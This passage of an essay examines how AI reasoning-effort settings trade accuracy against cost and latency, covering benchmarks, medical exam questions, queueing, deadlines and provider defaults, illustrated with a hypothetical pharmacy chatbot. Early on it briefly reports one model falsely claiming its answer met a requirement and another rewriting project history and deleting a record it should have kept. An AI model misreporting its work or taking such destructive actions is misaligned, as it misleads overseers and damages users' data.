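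The agents also checked their own work more at higher effort, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 at its lowest effort level to 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks that it failed at both. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a DNA sequence design task at low effort, but at its highest level it reported that its answer met a numerical requirement when the external test found that it didn't. GLM-5.2 did too much at maximum effort when cleaning up a software project, rewriting the project's history and deleting a record that it should have kept.

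### Starting low and trying again

An operator could avoid paying for high effort on easy tasks by choosing the level for each task. Sun and colleagues first let the models choose, showing them the task description and asking for the lowest level that would be enough. Overall, this did no better than picking levels at random.

A cruder method worked better. It tries the lowest effort level first and starts again at the highest if an external check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, this cut the median cost across models by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, with no loss of accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17.4%. All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks this way, but four cost more to run, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost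 rose by 88.3%.

Part of this success comes from giving the model two chances when it starts low and only one at the fixed high setting. Because the system keeps any correct first answer and otherwise falls back on the recorded high-effort runs, it can't do worse than those runs. The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer test, with two attempts for each approach. For GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort followed by xhigh solved 76.8% of tasks at $3.80 each, while two attempts at xhigh solved 79.9% at $6.04. Starting low was 37% cheaper and about three points less accurate.

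The method also depends on a check that can detect a wrong answer. Programmers can often run their code against a set of tests, but the man with the antibiotic has no similar check. His 3-second reply contained a correct warning about warfarin, so a check of its contents would have found no error, and the system would not have tried again.

Starting at low effort and relying on an imperfect check can produce more errors than going straight to high effort. Suppose low effort gets 20% of questions wrong, high effort gets 5% wrong, and the check catches 60% of the low-effort mistakes. That leaves wrong answers uncorrected on 8% of all questions, which is already more than the error rate of high effort alone.

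### Curves for frontier models

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes models' scores at each effort level on an index that combines several benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max. Running the whole index took 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, about 11 times as many. The setting just below max, xhigh, scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and max added one point for another $1.04 per task.

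The index also records how long OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes. The scores below come from a later version of the index, so they aren't comparable with Fable 5.1's.

| Effort level | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |

Moving from low to medium effort adds about 2.6 points per extra minute, while moving from xhigh to max adds about 0.2. The drift-diffusion model predicts this flattening, but other theories would probably predict similar flattening for an index of many different tasks.

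A combined index can also understate how much the effort setting matters for a particular job. On a set of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis found a gap of 407 Elo points between the best and worst effort levels of Claude Opus 5, while token use varied about eightfold. Elo ratings are based on comparisons between pairs, as in chess. By the usual formula, work at the best level would win about 91% of comparisons with work at the worst.

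Sometimes the software around the model matters more than the effort level. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can figure out how unfamiliar interactive environments work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max when it could carry forward only its own notes. With software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, including the one with no reasoning.

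With notes only, the full test cost $49,791 without reasoning and $26,098 at max effort, the opposite of what one would expect from the ceiling and the multiplier. A likely explanation is that a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves.

### When effort helps, does nothing or hurts

A test with eye charts shows how much the effect can vary between models. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four consumer chat apps in fast and thinking modes. The charts showed the letter E facing left, right, up or down, like those opticians use with children who can't read yet.

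| App | Accuracy, fast | Accuracy, thinking | Median time, fast | Median time, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 8 s | 85 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 11 s | 46 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 70 s | 104 s |

Claude's accuracy barely changed, rising from 76.3% to 78.9%. In fast mode, 73% of Grok's errors were reports that an E faced right, as it does in print, and thinking largely corrected these errors. GPT had little to correct, and its extra errors in thinking mode came mostly from charts it had read correctly in fast mode. Wasif and colleagues timed the apps with a stopwatch and didn't always know which version of a model they were using, so the times are rough.

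The same increase in effort can raise accuracy on one problem and lower it on a similar one. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of pictures from inside a piece of apparatus and asked what someone had done to it from outside. When effort was raised from low to high, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol's results also varied by apparatus, rising from 40% to 100% on swinging pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on patterns of stress in a transparent material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall from 70% to 50% is a difference of two questions.

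Effort settings make less difference to accuracy in web research. FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* compares low and high effort on more than 150 tasks, using models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 50.4% to 54.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed level and GPT-5 fell from 49.6% to 48.1%. FutureSearch concludes that higher effort hurts GPT-5, but a drop of 1.5 points on about 150 tasks could easily be noise. The company's earlier post, *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, suggests that models at higher effort doubt good findings and pursue marginal sources.

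*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent effect of effort when it gave seven current models 25 minutes to repair damaged neural networks. Gemini 4 Neon recovered 37% of the lost performance at medium effort and 28% at xhigh, though it recovered far more with a longer deadline.

### Medical questions

The best evidence on medicine comes from Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They compared two effort levels in three models on all 1,273 test questions from MedQA, a set of four-option American medical exam questions.

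| Model and levels | Accuracy, lower level | Accuracy, higher level | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low and high | 94.19% | 95.21% | +1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low and high | 95.52% | 94.58% | −0.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low and xhigh | 94.11% | 95.44% | +1.34 |

None of the changes was statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. Switching reasoning on made a much larger difference. Kimi K2.5 scored 85.0% without reasoning and 94.5% with it, while its median response time rose from 1.7 to 44.3 seconds.

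The earlier formula for the cost of an error can help decide whether reasoning is worth the delay. With reasoning, Kimi K2.5 made about 9.5 fewer errors per hundred questions and took about 43 seconds longer on each. By that formula, reasoning is worthwhile if a wrong answer is worse than a wait of seven and a half minutes. The true break-even point is probably higher, because one question in twenty took more than eight minutes and the median doesn't reflect such delays. Even so, few patients would risk muscle damage to avoid a wait of roughly that length.

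An accuracy gain that isn't statistically significant can still justify higher effort if the added cost is tiny. Running GPT-6 Luna at high effort cost about four cents more per thousand questions and left the median response time at 2.5 seconds. If the measured gain is real, those four cents prevent about ten errors, and if it isn't, the operator has lost very little. This reasoning wouldn't support high effort for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which cost more and made 12 more mistakes at high effort.

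Median times can hide very slow answers. Qwen3.8-27B had a shorter median at xhigh effort than at low, 6.2 seconds against 7.8, but the slowest 5% of its answers took at least 138 seconds at xhigh and at least 20 at low. Those slow answers matter more than the typical ones to the parent whose child has swallowed warfarin.

Choosing a better model improved scores more than raising the effort did. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, 96.86%, at low effort, with a median time of 2.5 seconds. Kimi K2.5 took almost 18 times as long and scored lower.

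These exam results are little help in predicting the mistake that threatens the man with the antibiotic. An exam question lists the possible answers, so the model never has to produce the right one unprompted. His chatbot failed because it didn't mention simvastatin. High effort might help much more with such omissions, since checking six pairs of drugs takes longer than picking one of four options, but MedQA can't be used to measure that. The questions are also public, so some models may have been trained on them.

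### More reasoning, the same biases

Medical advice also involves judgment, and people often hope that a model that thinks longer will be less easily swayed. Kraishan's study of token ceilings tested this with 30 descriptions of business decisions. Each had two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice, such as an irrelevant number or wording that emphasized losses instead of gains. The difference between a model's answers to the two versions measured its bias. Seven models, four of them reasoning models, gave 12,350 answers in all.

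No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more reasoning. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than comparable models without reasoning, but the difference could have been due to chance. Of the six biases, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, ran in the same direction as in people. On four of the others, the models leaned the opposite way, as though overcorrecting.

An instruction to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The study also covers a limited range of reasoning lengths, since GPT-5.1 never averaged more than 118 tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 only about 620. Much longer reasoning in newer models might do better.

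In the drift-diffusion model, taking longer to accumulate evidence reduces the effect of a biased starting point but doesn't correct a bias in the evidence itself. Kraishan's results look more like biased evidence. If the man mentions that his brother took the same drugs without trouble, a higher effort level may not stop that remark from influencing the reply.

### Measuring the level for a high-stakes service

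To choose an effort level for its chatbot, a pharmacy chain needs to test the model it will use on questions like those its customers ask, rather than rely on a published curve. The model should write its answers out in full, so that omissions count as errors. The chain should also penalize a missed drug interaction far more heavily than a clumsy sentence, because the effort level with the best average score may not be the one with the fewest dangerous mistakes.

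Such a test has to be large. Suppose high effort corrects the answers to 2% of questions and makes correct answers wrong on another 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the chain would have to test about 2,350 questions at both levels. Freyer and colleagues used little more than half that many, which helps explain why they found no clear result for changes of about one point.

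The chain should run the test inside the finished product. With the same instructions, Claude scored 98.6% on the eye charts through Anthropic's developer interface and about 72% in the consumer app's fast mode. Thinking mode in the app raised the score by only two points. Almost the whole gap came from charts on which every E faced up, a pattern that an overall score would not have revealed.

The effect of high effort can change with a new version of the model. In FutureSearch's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing from high effort. Its successor, Opus 4.6, gained 1.9 points, but high effort more than doubled the cost and raised the average wait from 73 seconds to 183.

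## Deadlines, latency targets and busy servers

How long an answer takes depends on both the effort level and how many other people are using the server. The harm from a late answer depends on the kind of time limit.

### What happens when an answer is late

Under a hard deadline, a late answer is worthless. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) mentions an automated laboratory that has to stop a chemical reaction after 35 seconds. If the model has not answered by a deadline like this, the laboratory's software runs a fallback, such as rejecting the sample.

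A latency target is less strict than a deadline because a late answer still arrives. If a pharmacy chain aims to answer 95% of questions within ten seconds, the man with the antibiotic may have to wait longer, but he still gets his warning about simvastatin.

Users also have limited patience, which varies. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach (2026) describes using the highest settings at first. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 146 seconds to start writing. Dubach eventually settled on high effort in fast mode, although high effort scores four points lower than max on the Artificial Analysis index. A user who gives up has in effect set a hard deadline, but the operator doesn't control what the user does next, and the man might close the chat after a minute and take both drugs.

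### Averages and the slowest answers

A typical response time gives little idea of how many answers will miss a deadline. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median response time of 2.5 seconds with thinking on. Even so, 30% of its answers would have missed a 4-second deadline, and 10% would have missed a 6-second deadline.

Operators therefore usually state latency targets as percentiles. The 99th-percentile latency is the time within which 99% of answers arrive. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) gives the 95th percentile of the time to the first token as a typical measure. This measure can be misleading for a reasoning model if the first token belongs to hidden reasoning, because the user may not see anything for another minute.

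Slow answers become more common when a reply depends on several requests. Suppose the chatbot sends a separate request for each of the man's six regular medicines and waits for all six. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the 99th-percentile latency is 5.9%.

Providers' guarantees don't ensure that deployers meet their own latency targets either. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a target of more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time, for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 80 tokens per second, a 150-token reply takes about two seconds and a 4,500-token reply takes about 56, so a deployer can miss a ten-second target even when OpenAI meets its own. Microsoft calculates a similar target from the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests in a period could be slower than the target. OpenAI lists no latency guarantee for its GPT-6 models.

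### Late answers can be the valuable ones

Barazandeh and colleagues simulated two laboratory processes, drawing optical fibre and making semiconductor particles called quantum dots. After one, three or five noisy measurements, a model decided what to do with a sample. Accepting a good sample earned one point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting a sample earned nothing. The researchers had specified every probability in the simulation, so they could calculate the best decision exactly. They measured a model's regret, the number of points it would lose on average by not making the best decision.

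In the first experiment, the researchers ignored response times and gave Haiku 1,200 decisions. Its regret was 0.268 without thinking and 0.057 with thinking at low effort. Without thinking, Haiku often asked to continue working on a good sample when no time was left, and avoiding this mistake accounted for most of the improvement. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable gain.

They then imposed deadlines and allowed Haiku only to accept or reject each sample. If an answer came late, the software rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, Haiku earned 0.123 points more per decision when it thought first than when it answered directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, it earned only 0.005 more, because nearly half of the answers it gave after thinking were late.

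The researchers tested which answers a short deadline discards by collecting answers to 1,200 new decisions with a 60-second limit and checking which arrived within 2.1 seconds. With thinking enabled, on-time answers were worth an average of 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample, while late answers were worth 0.251 points more, about five times as much. Haiku could choose how much to think, and 96% of its on-time answers used no thinking tokens.

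This pattern can mislead an operator who measures accuracy and speed separately. Suppose a model's answers are worth 0.2 points more than the fallback on average, and half of them arrive on time. An operator who multiplies these figures will expect a gain of 0.1 per question. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 more than the fallback and the late ones 0.35 more, the average is still 0.2, while the actual gain is half of 0.05, or 0.025, which is a quarter of what the operator expected.

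The error comes from the covariance between arriving on time and being valuable, which measures how far the two go together. When all the answers are valid, it can be calculated as

overestimate = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable, and the prediction is too low if late answers are worth less.

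For Haiku at 2.1 seconds, multiplying the two averages gave a predicted gain of 0.073, but the actual gain from thinking was only 0.023. Some of this error came from mixing different kinds of decisions. Predicting separately for groups of similar decisions lowered the average prediction to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. Answering without thinking gained about 0.05, so it was the better choice at that deadline. A repeat with 300 new decisions produced a similar overestimate, but thinking did slightly better than answering without it, by a margin that could have been due to chance.

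The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were less clear. Its regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found no clear sign that a longer deadline made thinking more useful. Sonnet's fast mode was already about as good as Haiku with thinking, so thinking may have had little room to improve it.

These are artificial tasks that a short program can solve perfectly, so they don't show how much a real laboratory or pharmacy would lose. The study also can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of difficulty, because harder decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain. But the pattern matters more than its cause to an operator with a hard deadline. If the same pattern holds for drug questions, a short deadline will mostly remove answers like the one that mentions simvastatin.

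### One person's thinking, another person's wait

Suppose questions reach a pharmacy chatbot at random, one every 20 seconds on average, and its server answers them one at a time. If an answer takes 10 seconds on average, the server is busy half the time. Users then wait 20 seconds on average, including time in the queue.

The operator raises the effort level, and the average answer now takes 16 seconds to produce. The server is busy 80% of the time, and the average response time rises to 80 seconds. On average, each answer takes six seconds longer to produce, and each customer waits 54 seconds longer in the queue.

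Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue, which has random arrivals, exponentially distributed service times and one server. If λ is the number of arrivals per second and m is the average service time,

average response time = m/(1 − λm).

When requests arrive at a rate of λ = 0.05 per second, the average total time, including the wait in the queue, is 10/0.5 = 20 seconds if the average answer takes the server 10 seconds, and 16/0.2 = 80 seconds if it takes 16. The 99th percentile rises from 92 seconds to just over six minutes. If the average answer took 20 seconds, the queue would grow without limit.

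A few long answers can cause much of the delay. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, use the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, which covers any mix of service times:

average time in queue = λ × (average of the squared service time) / (2(1 − λm)).

If every answer takes exactly 10 seconds, customers queue for 5 seconds on average. If nine answers in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 55, the average answer still takes 10 seconds, but customers queue for an average of 16. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) uses the same kind of model to choose a token cap. A cap can shorten the queue considerably while affecting only a few answers, but those may answer the hardest questions.

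Ozbas and Bastopcu also calculated how many reasoning tokens a server should spend on each of six kinds of question. They fitted their model to measurements of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and valued a correct answer at 30 seconds of average response time. The best plan gave about 340 tokens to school arithmetic and none to AIME competition problems or the GPQA science questions.

At that value per correct answer, 1,000 tokens of reasoning on an AIME problem would take 12 seconds and raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a gain worth only 3 seconds. The plan therefore allots no reasoning to these problems, and in the fitted model the server gets all of them wrong. That may suit a quiz service, but a pharmacy that put the same value on every correct answer could end up giving its hardest drug questions no reasoning.

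### Many answers at once

Most large servers use batching, in which each pass of the model adds a token to many answers at once. A new question can start before earlier ones finish, but the model generates each answer more slowly as the batch gets larger.

Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU and a 45-second deadline. They sent either 8 or 56 requests at once and tracked 72 thinking-mode answers at each load.

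| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Average time to receive a thinking answer | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Thinking answers that met the deadline | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Under the heavier load, total output tripled but the number of thinking answers that met the deadline fell from 57 to 1, a drop that an operator who watched only total output would have missed. The heavier load added 48 seconds, of which 40 came from slower generation and most of the rest from a later start. The deadline left room for about 1,500 tokens at the lighter load but only about 600 at the heavier one.

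Answers given without thinking did much better. They were only seven tokens long, and all of them met the deadline at both loads. In a separate test with 56 requests, switching 42 from direct answers to thinking delayed the short answers among the rest by only 0.15 seconds on average. So on a server with batching, one customer's long reasoning may barely affect someone asking about opening hours, but it can delay another customer who also needs a long answer.

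The test covers one small model on one chip, and its simultaneous bursts of requests are harsher than ordinary traffic. In an earlier trial with the model's thinking turned off, as many as 56 simulated laboratories running at once didn't fully load the chip.

### When a busy server gives a different answer

Server load can affect accuracy even if the model and the effort setting stay the same. With a hard deadline, more answers arrive late on a busier server, so the fallback replaces more of them. An operator could also shorten the reasoning at busy times.

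*LASER* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small local servers that shortens reasoning when the server is busy. It normally stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in a trial answer exceeds 95%. When the number of active requests is twice the target, it lowers that threshold to about 92% and halves the maximum number of reasoning steps.

The system uses a question's length as a rough guide to its difficulty. By default, a question of 50 tokens or fewer gets at most six reasoning steps when the server is quiet and at most three when the load is twice the target. The man's question about clarithromycin could easily be that short. He might get the simvastatin warning late at night, when the server is quiet, but not on a Monday morning, when it is busy. Nothing in either reply would show him the difference.

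In simulations with two small models, this reduced average latency by 17% to 38% compared with a fixed threshold, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. For one of the models, the accuracy loss ranged from 1.4 to 5.0 points across four sets of questions. Even with this reduction in latency, only 13.6% of the other model's answers met the 30-second target at the heaviest load.

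For a medical service, the operator would also need to know which answers changed. An accuracy test on a quiet server can't show this, so the operator should repeat the test at the heaviest load it expects.

### Getting more from a short time limit

When an operator knows how fast its server generates text, it can convert a time limit into a token budget. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 open models on mathematics problems with such budgets. Models cut off at the limit often hadn't given an answer. The researchers got better results when they interrupted the model 25 tokens early and told it that time was up and it should give its final answer.

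Asking for a quick answer first and a check afterwards also helped. With 175 tokens for each school arithmetic problem, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 88.0% this way and 51.2% when it reasoned step by step before answering. If time ran out during the check, the model already had an answer to deliver.

The best model also depended on the time limit. On one graphics chip, a model with 7 billion parameters was the most accurate under tight limits, but versions with 14 and 32 billion overtook it as the limits relaxed. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but Barazandeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in current ones. On a set of laboratory decisions weighted towards hard cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.454 points per decision when it had enough time and 0.047 within 2.1 seconds. Sonnet's fast mode scored 0.284 within 2.1 seconds, more than any other setup they tested.

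### Paying for a place in the queue

Several providers let deployers pay to have their requests handled first. Google added a priority tier and a cheaper, slower one called Flex in April 2026, as Loher and Harrirou (2026) announced in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*. Google's *Priority inference* compares the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Price compared with standard | Expected response time |
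|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75% to 100% more | Seconds |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes |
| Flex | Half | 1 to 15 minutes |
| Batch | Half | Up to 24 hours |

Priority doesn't by itself add capacity. In the queue with an average response time of 80 seconds, customers wait an average of 64 seconds before the server starts on their question. If a quarter of them pay to go first, their average wait falls to 16 seconds, while everyone else's rises to 80. The average over all customers is still 64 seconds. Batching reduces this effect, and a provider can spend the extra revenue on more chips, but some customers still have to wait during a sudden rush.

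The paid tiers also have limits. Google moves requests above a customer's priority limit to standard processing and labels the response so the deployer can tell. Microsoft may do the same at peak times, or when a customer's traffic grows by more than 50% in under 15 minutes. A drug recall could easily cause such a jump at a pharmacy chain, just when its customers most need quick answers. Anthropic's *Service tiers* states that the company no longer sells new priority commitments and that standard requests get "best-effort availability".

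These tiers sort requests by what the deployer pays, which may have little to do with the stakes. The pharmacy chain could send drug questions to the priority tier and questions about opening hours to the standard one, but its software would first have to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### Choosing the fallback

Even with priority, some answers will be late, so an operator with a hard deadline has to decide in advance what happens then. In the laboratory study, the software rejected the sample, which was safe because it wasted at most one good sample. Barazandeh and colleagues also rescored the same answers as if the software had accepted the sample whenever an answer was late. At 2.1 seconds, thinking delivered 0.025 points less per decision than answering directly when late answers led to rejection, and 0.222 points less when they led to acceptance.

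The operator should judge a fallback by the harm it would do on the questions that run late, which may be harder than average. The earlier example of Chow's rule assigned a loss of 100 to an error and a loss of 5 to handing a question to a pharmacist. With those losses, a fallback that tells customers "no interactions found" is worse than a hand-off if it is wrong on more than 5% of the late questions. Its average error rate over all questions could make it look much safer than it is.

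A system can request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, use the thinking answer if it arrives in time, and otherwise fall back on the fast one. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers, it beat the better single mode by 0.0077 points per decision but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive. For the man with the antibiotic, the fast answer would be the 3-second reply that leaves out simvastatin. The chatbot should add that it hasn't finished checking his other medicines and that he should speak to a pharmacist before taking the antibiotic.

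If the fallback sends customers to a person, that person has to be available when the server is busiest. Suppose 1,000 questions arrive in an hour and 30% of the answers are late. If each late question takes a pharmacist three minutes, the chain needs 15 pharmacists for that hour. With only two on duty, most of those customers would have to wait again for a pharmacist.

When a parent reports that their child has swallowed warfarin, the chatbot should tell them to call for help immediately, without waiting for a deadline, because the safe action is known in advance. The chatbot should do any further reasoning during the call.

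## The provider as the one who chooses

A pharmacy chain can write its own fallback, but by then the provider has trained the model, chosen the default effort level and decided which other levels to offer. The provider knows more about the model than anyone else, which is a good reason to leave these choices to it. But the provider pays for the extra computation, while other people suffer from most of the mistakes.

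### What the provider can see

A provider can measure the whole speed-accuracy curve, while a user sees one answer at one setting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that it chooses each model's effort levels as points on a similar curve, then makes one of them the default.

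The provider also knows which other settings matter. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long history. A customer with the same poor results might have paid for more reasoning effort instead, or given up on the model.

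The provider also has enough traffic to compare effort levels quickly. To distinguish 95% accuracy from 96% by assigning queries at random to two effort levels, it needs about 6,700 queries at each level. A service that answers a million questions a day receives enough for both levels in about 20 minutes. The provider also runs the shared servers, where OpenAI describes balancing load and storing repeated work to get more output from the same hardware. Only the provider can move computing time between users' questions, for example from a thousand about opening hours to one about warfarin.

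But the 20-minute experiment works only if the provider can tell right answers from wrong ones. The provider automatically records the latency of every query but almost never learns whether a medical answer was complete. User ratings may not show this either, because the man with the antibiotic might well have given his 3-second reply a thumbs up.

### The Claude Code default of March 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming agent, with effort set to high by default. Some users complained that Claude occasionally thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, but it was much faster and avoided the occasional very long waits. It also made users' allowances last longer.

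On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product. *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs* (Maier, 2026) quotes a member of the Claude Code team who called the new setting "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users".

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff", because users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks. By late April the default was xhigh for the newer Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

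Some of those who stayed on medium may have been happy with it, while others may have been unhappy but not connected the bad code to a setting. The default determined how much reasoning most people got, even after Anthropic had pointed out the alternative. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't change the default.

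Anthropic disclosed two other faults at the same time, neither of them a change of effort level. On 26 March it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, so that they would resume faster. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which left Claude without a record of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes it also used up some customers' allowances faster. On 16 April Anthropic instructed Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Wider testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

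Because of the overlap, it is impossible to say how much of the trouble the lower default caused. If a programmer got bad code on 5 April, the cause may have been medium effort, the bug or chance. Still, Anthropic had intended all three changes to save time or text, and each made the product worse in a way the company had missed or underestimated in testing.

Anthropic admits that the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same difficulty with an earlier set of bugs. Anthropic also regarded long-idle sessions as a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read this, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

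A frozen screen appears in the provider's records immediately, while slightly worse answers lead, if at all, to a few ambiguous complaints weeks later. A provider that adjusts its defaults based on this evidence will therefore tend to favour speed, even if it isn't trying to save money.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers use, and that it would improve its code review tool. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model and measure the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would get a trial period, a broader set of tests and a gradual release. OpenAI had already taken the first of these steps after complaints about Codex, its own programming agent. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that the company moved all internal use to the same setup as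 its customers'.

The trial period and gradual release should cover any future cut in the default effort. They would catch a loss that programmers notice within weeks. These measures would help much less with a medical service, where users may never notice the loss, unless the broader tests check answers for dangerous omissions. Anthropic also didn't promise to publish the measured loss in accuracy before it lowers a default again.

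### Two less certain cases

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI had lowered the reasoning values behind GPT-5.6 Sol's effort settings, so the same label would now give less thinking. In a 12 July statement quoted by Willison, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, announced changes that would make the model "more efficient across the board" and use less of each customer's allowance, with the exact effect to be published later.

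That statement fits the users' suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Shorter reasoning would reduce usage, but so would better caching or sending the model less unnecessary text, and OpenAI describes working on both. Some users' evidence pointed the other way. In *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber using Sol at high effort reported going through two weekly allowances in half a day, when one used to last a full day of intensive work at the same setting. A cut in reasoning alone should have made the allowance last longer. The subscriber wondered whether the cause was the reasoning budget, the caching, the way OpenAI counted context or the rate at which it charged Sol against the limit.

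OpenAI later acknowledged part of the problem with allowances. According to 机器之心's *Claude Code额度“明升实降”* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sottiaux said in August that the team had reviewed thousands of user reports and fixed several faults that were using up allowances. The same allowance should then go 10% to 50% further. This supports users' complaints about their limits, but not the claim about lower reasoning values, which remains a user report.

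In August there were also reports that Anthropic was running an effort test in Claude Code. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced a change to allowances, which limit how much work a subscriber can request, not how much Claude thinks about each request. The standard weekly limit would rise permanently by 25% from 14 September, but this replaced a temporary 50% increase, so users would have 17% less than they had at the time. The announcement neither confirms nor refutes an effort test, so the claim that there was one should also count as a user report.

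Such a test would not be unusual. In April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said openly that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for its Teams and Enterprise customers. Companies have to run experiments to learn which default is best, but the objection is to running them on people who believe the meaning of "high" has not changed.

### Letting a router decide

A default gives everyone the same effort level, whatever they ask. An automatic router could do better by choosing the level for each query. OpenAI tried this on a very large scale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

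GPT-5's router failed for part of its first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. But the router brought reasoning to people who had never asked for it. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%.

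In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest plans to reasoning. After that, they got the fast model unless they selected the slower one. OpenAI had given millions of people more reasoning and then took it away from those who didn't select it, both times without users changing a setting.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. It argued that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

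Many users objected when they noticed the switch later that month. Some had paid for access to the older GPT-4o because they liked its manner, and felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Some complained that harmless but emotional messages had triggered the switch. Others objected mainly that the app didn't announce the change. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

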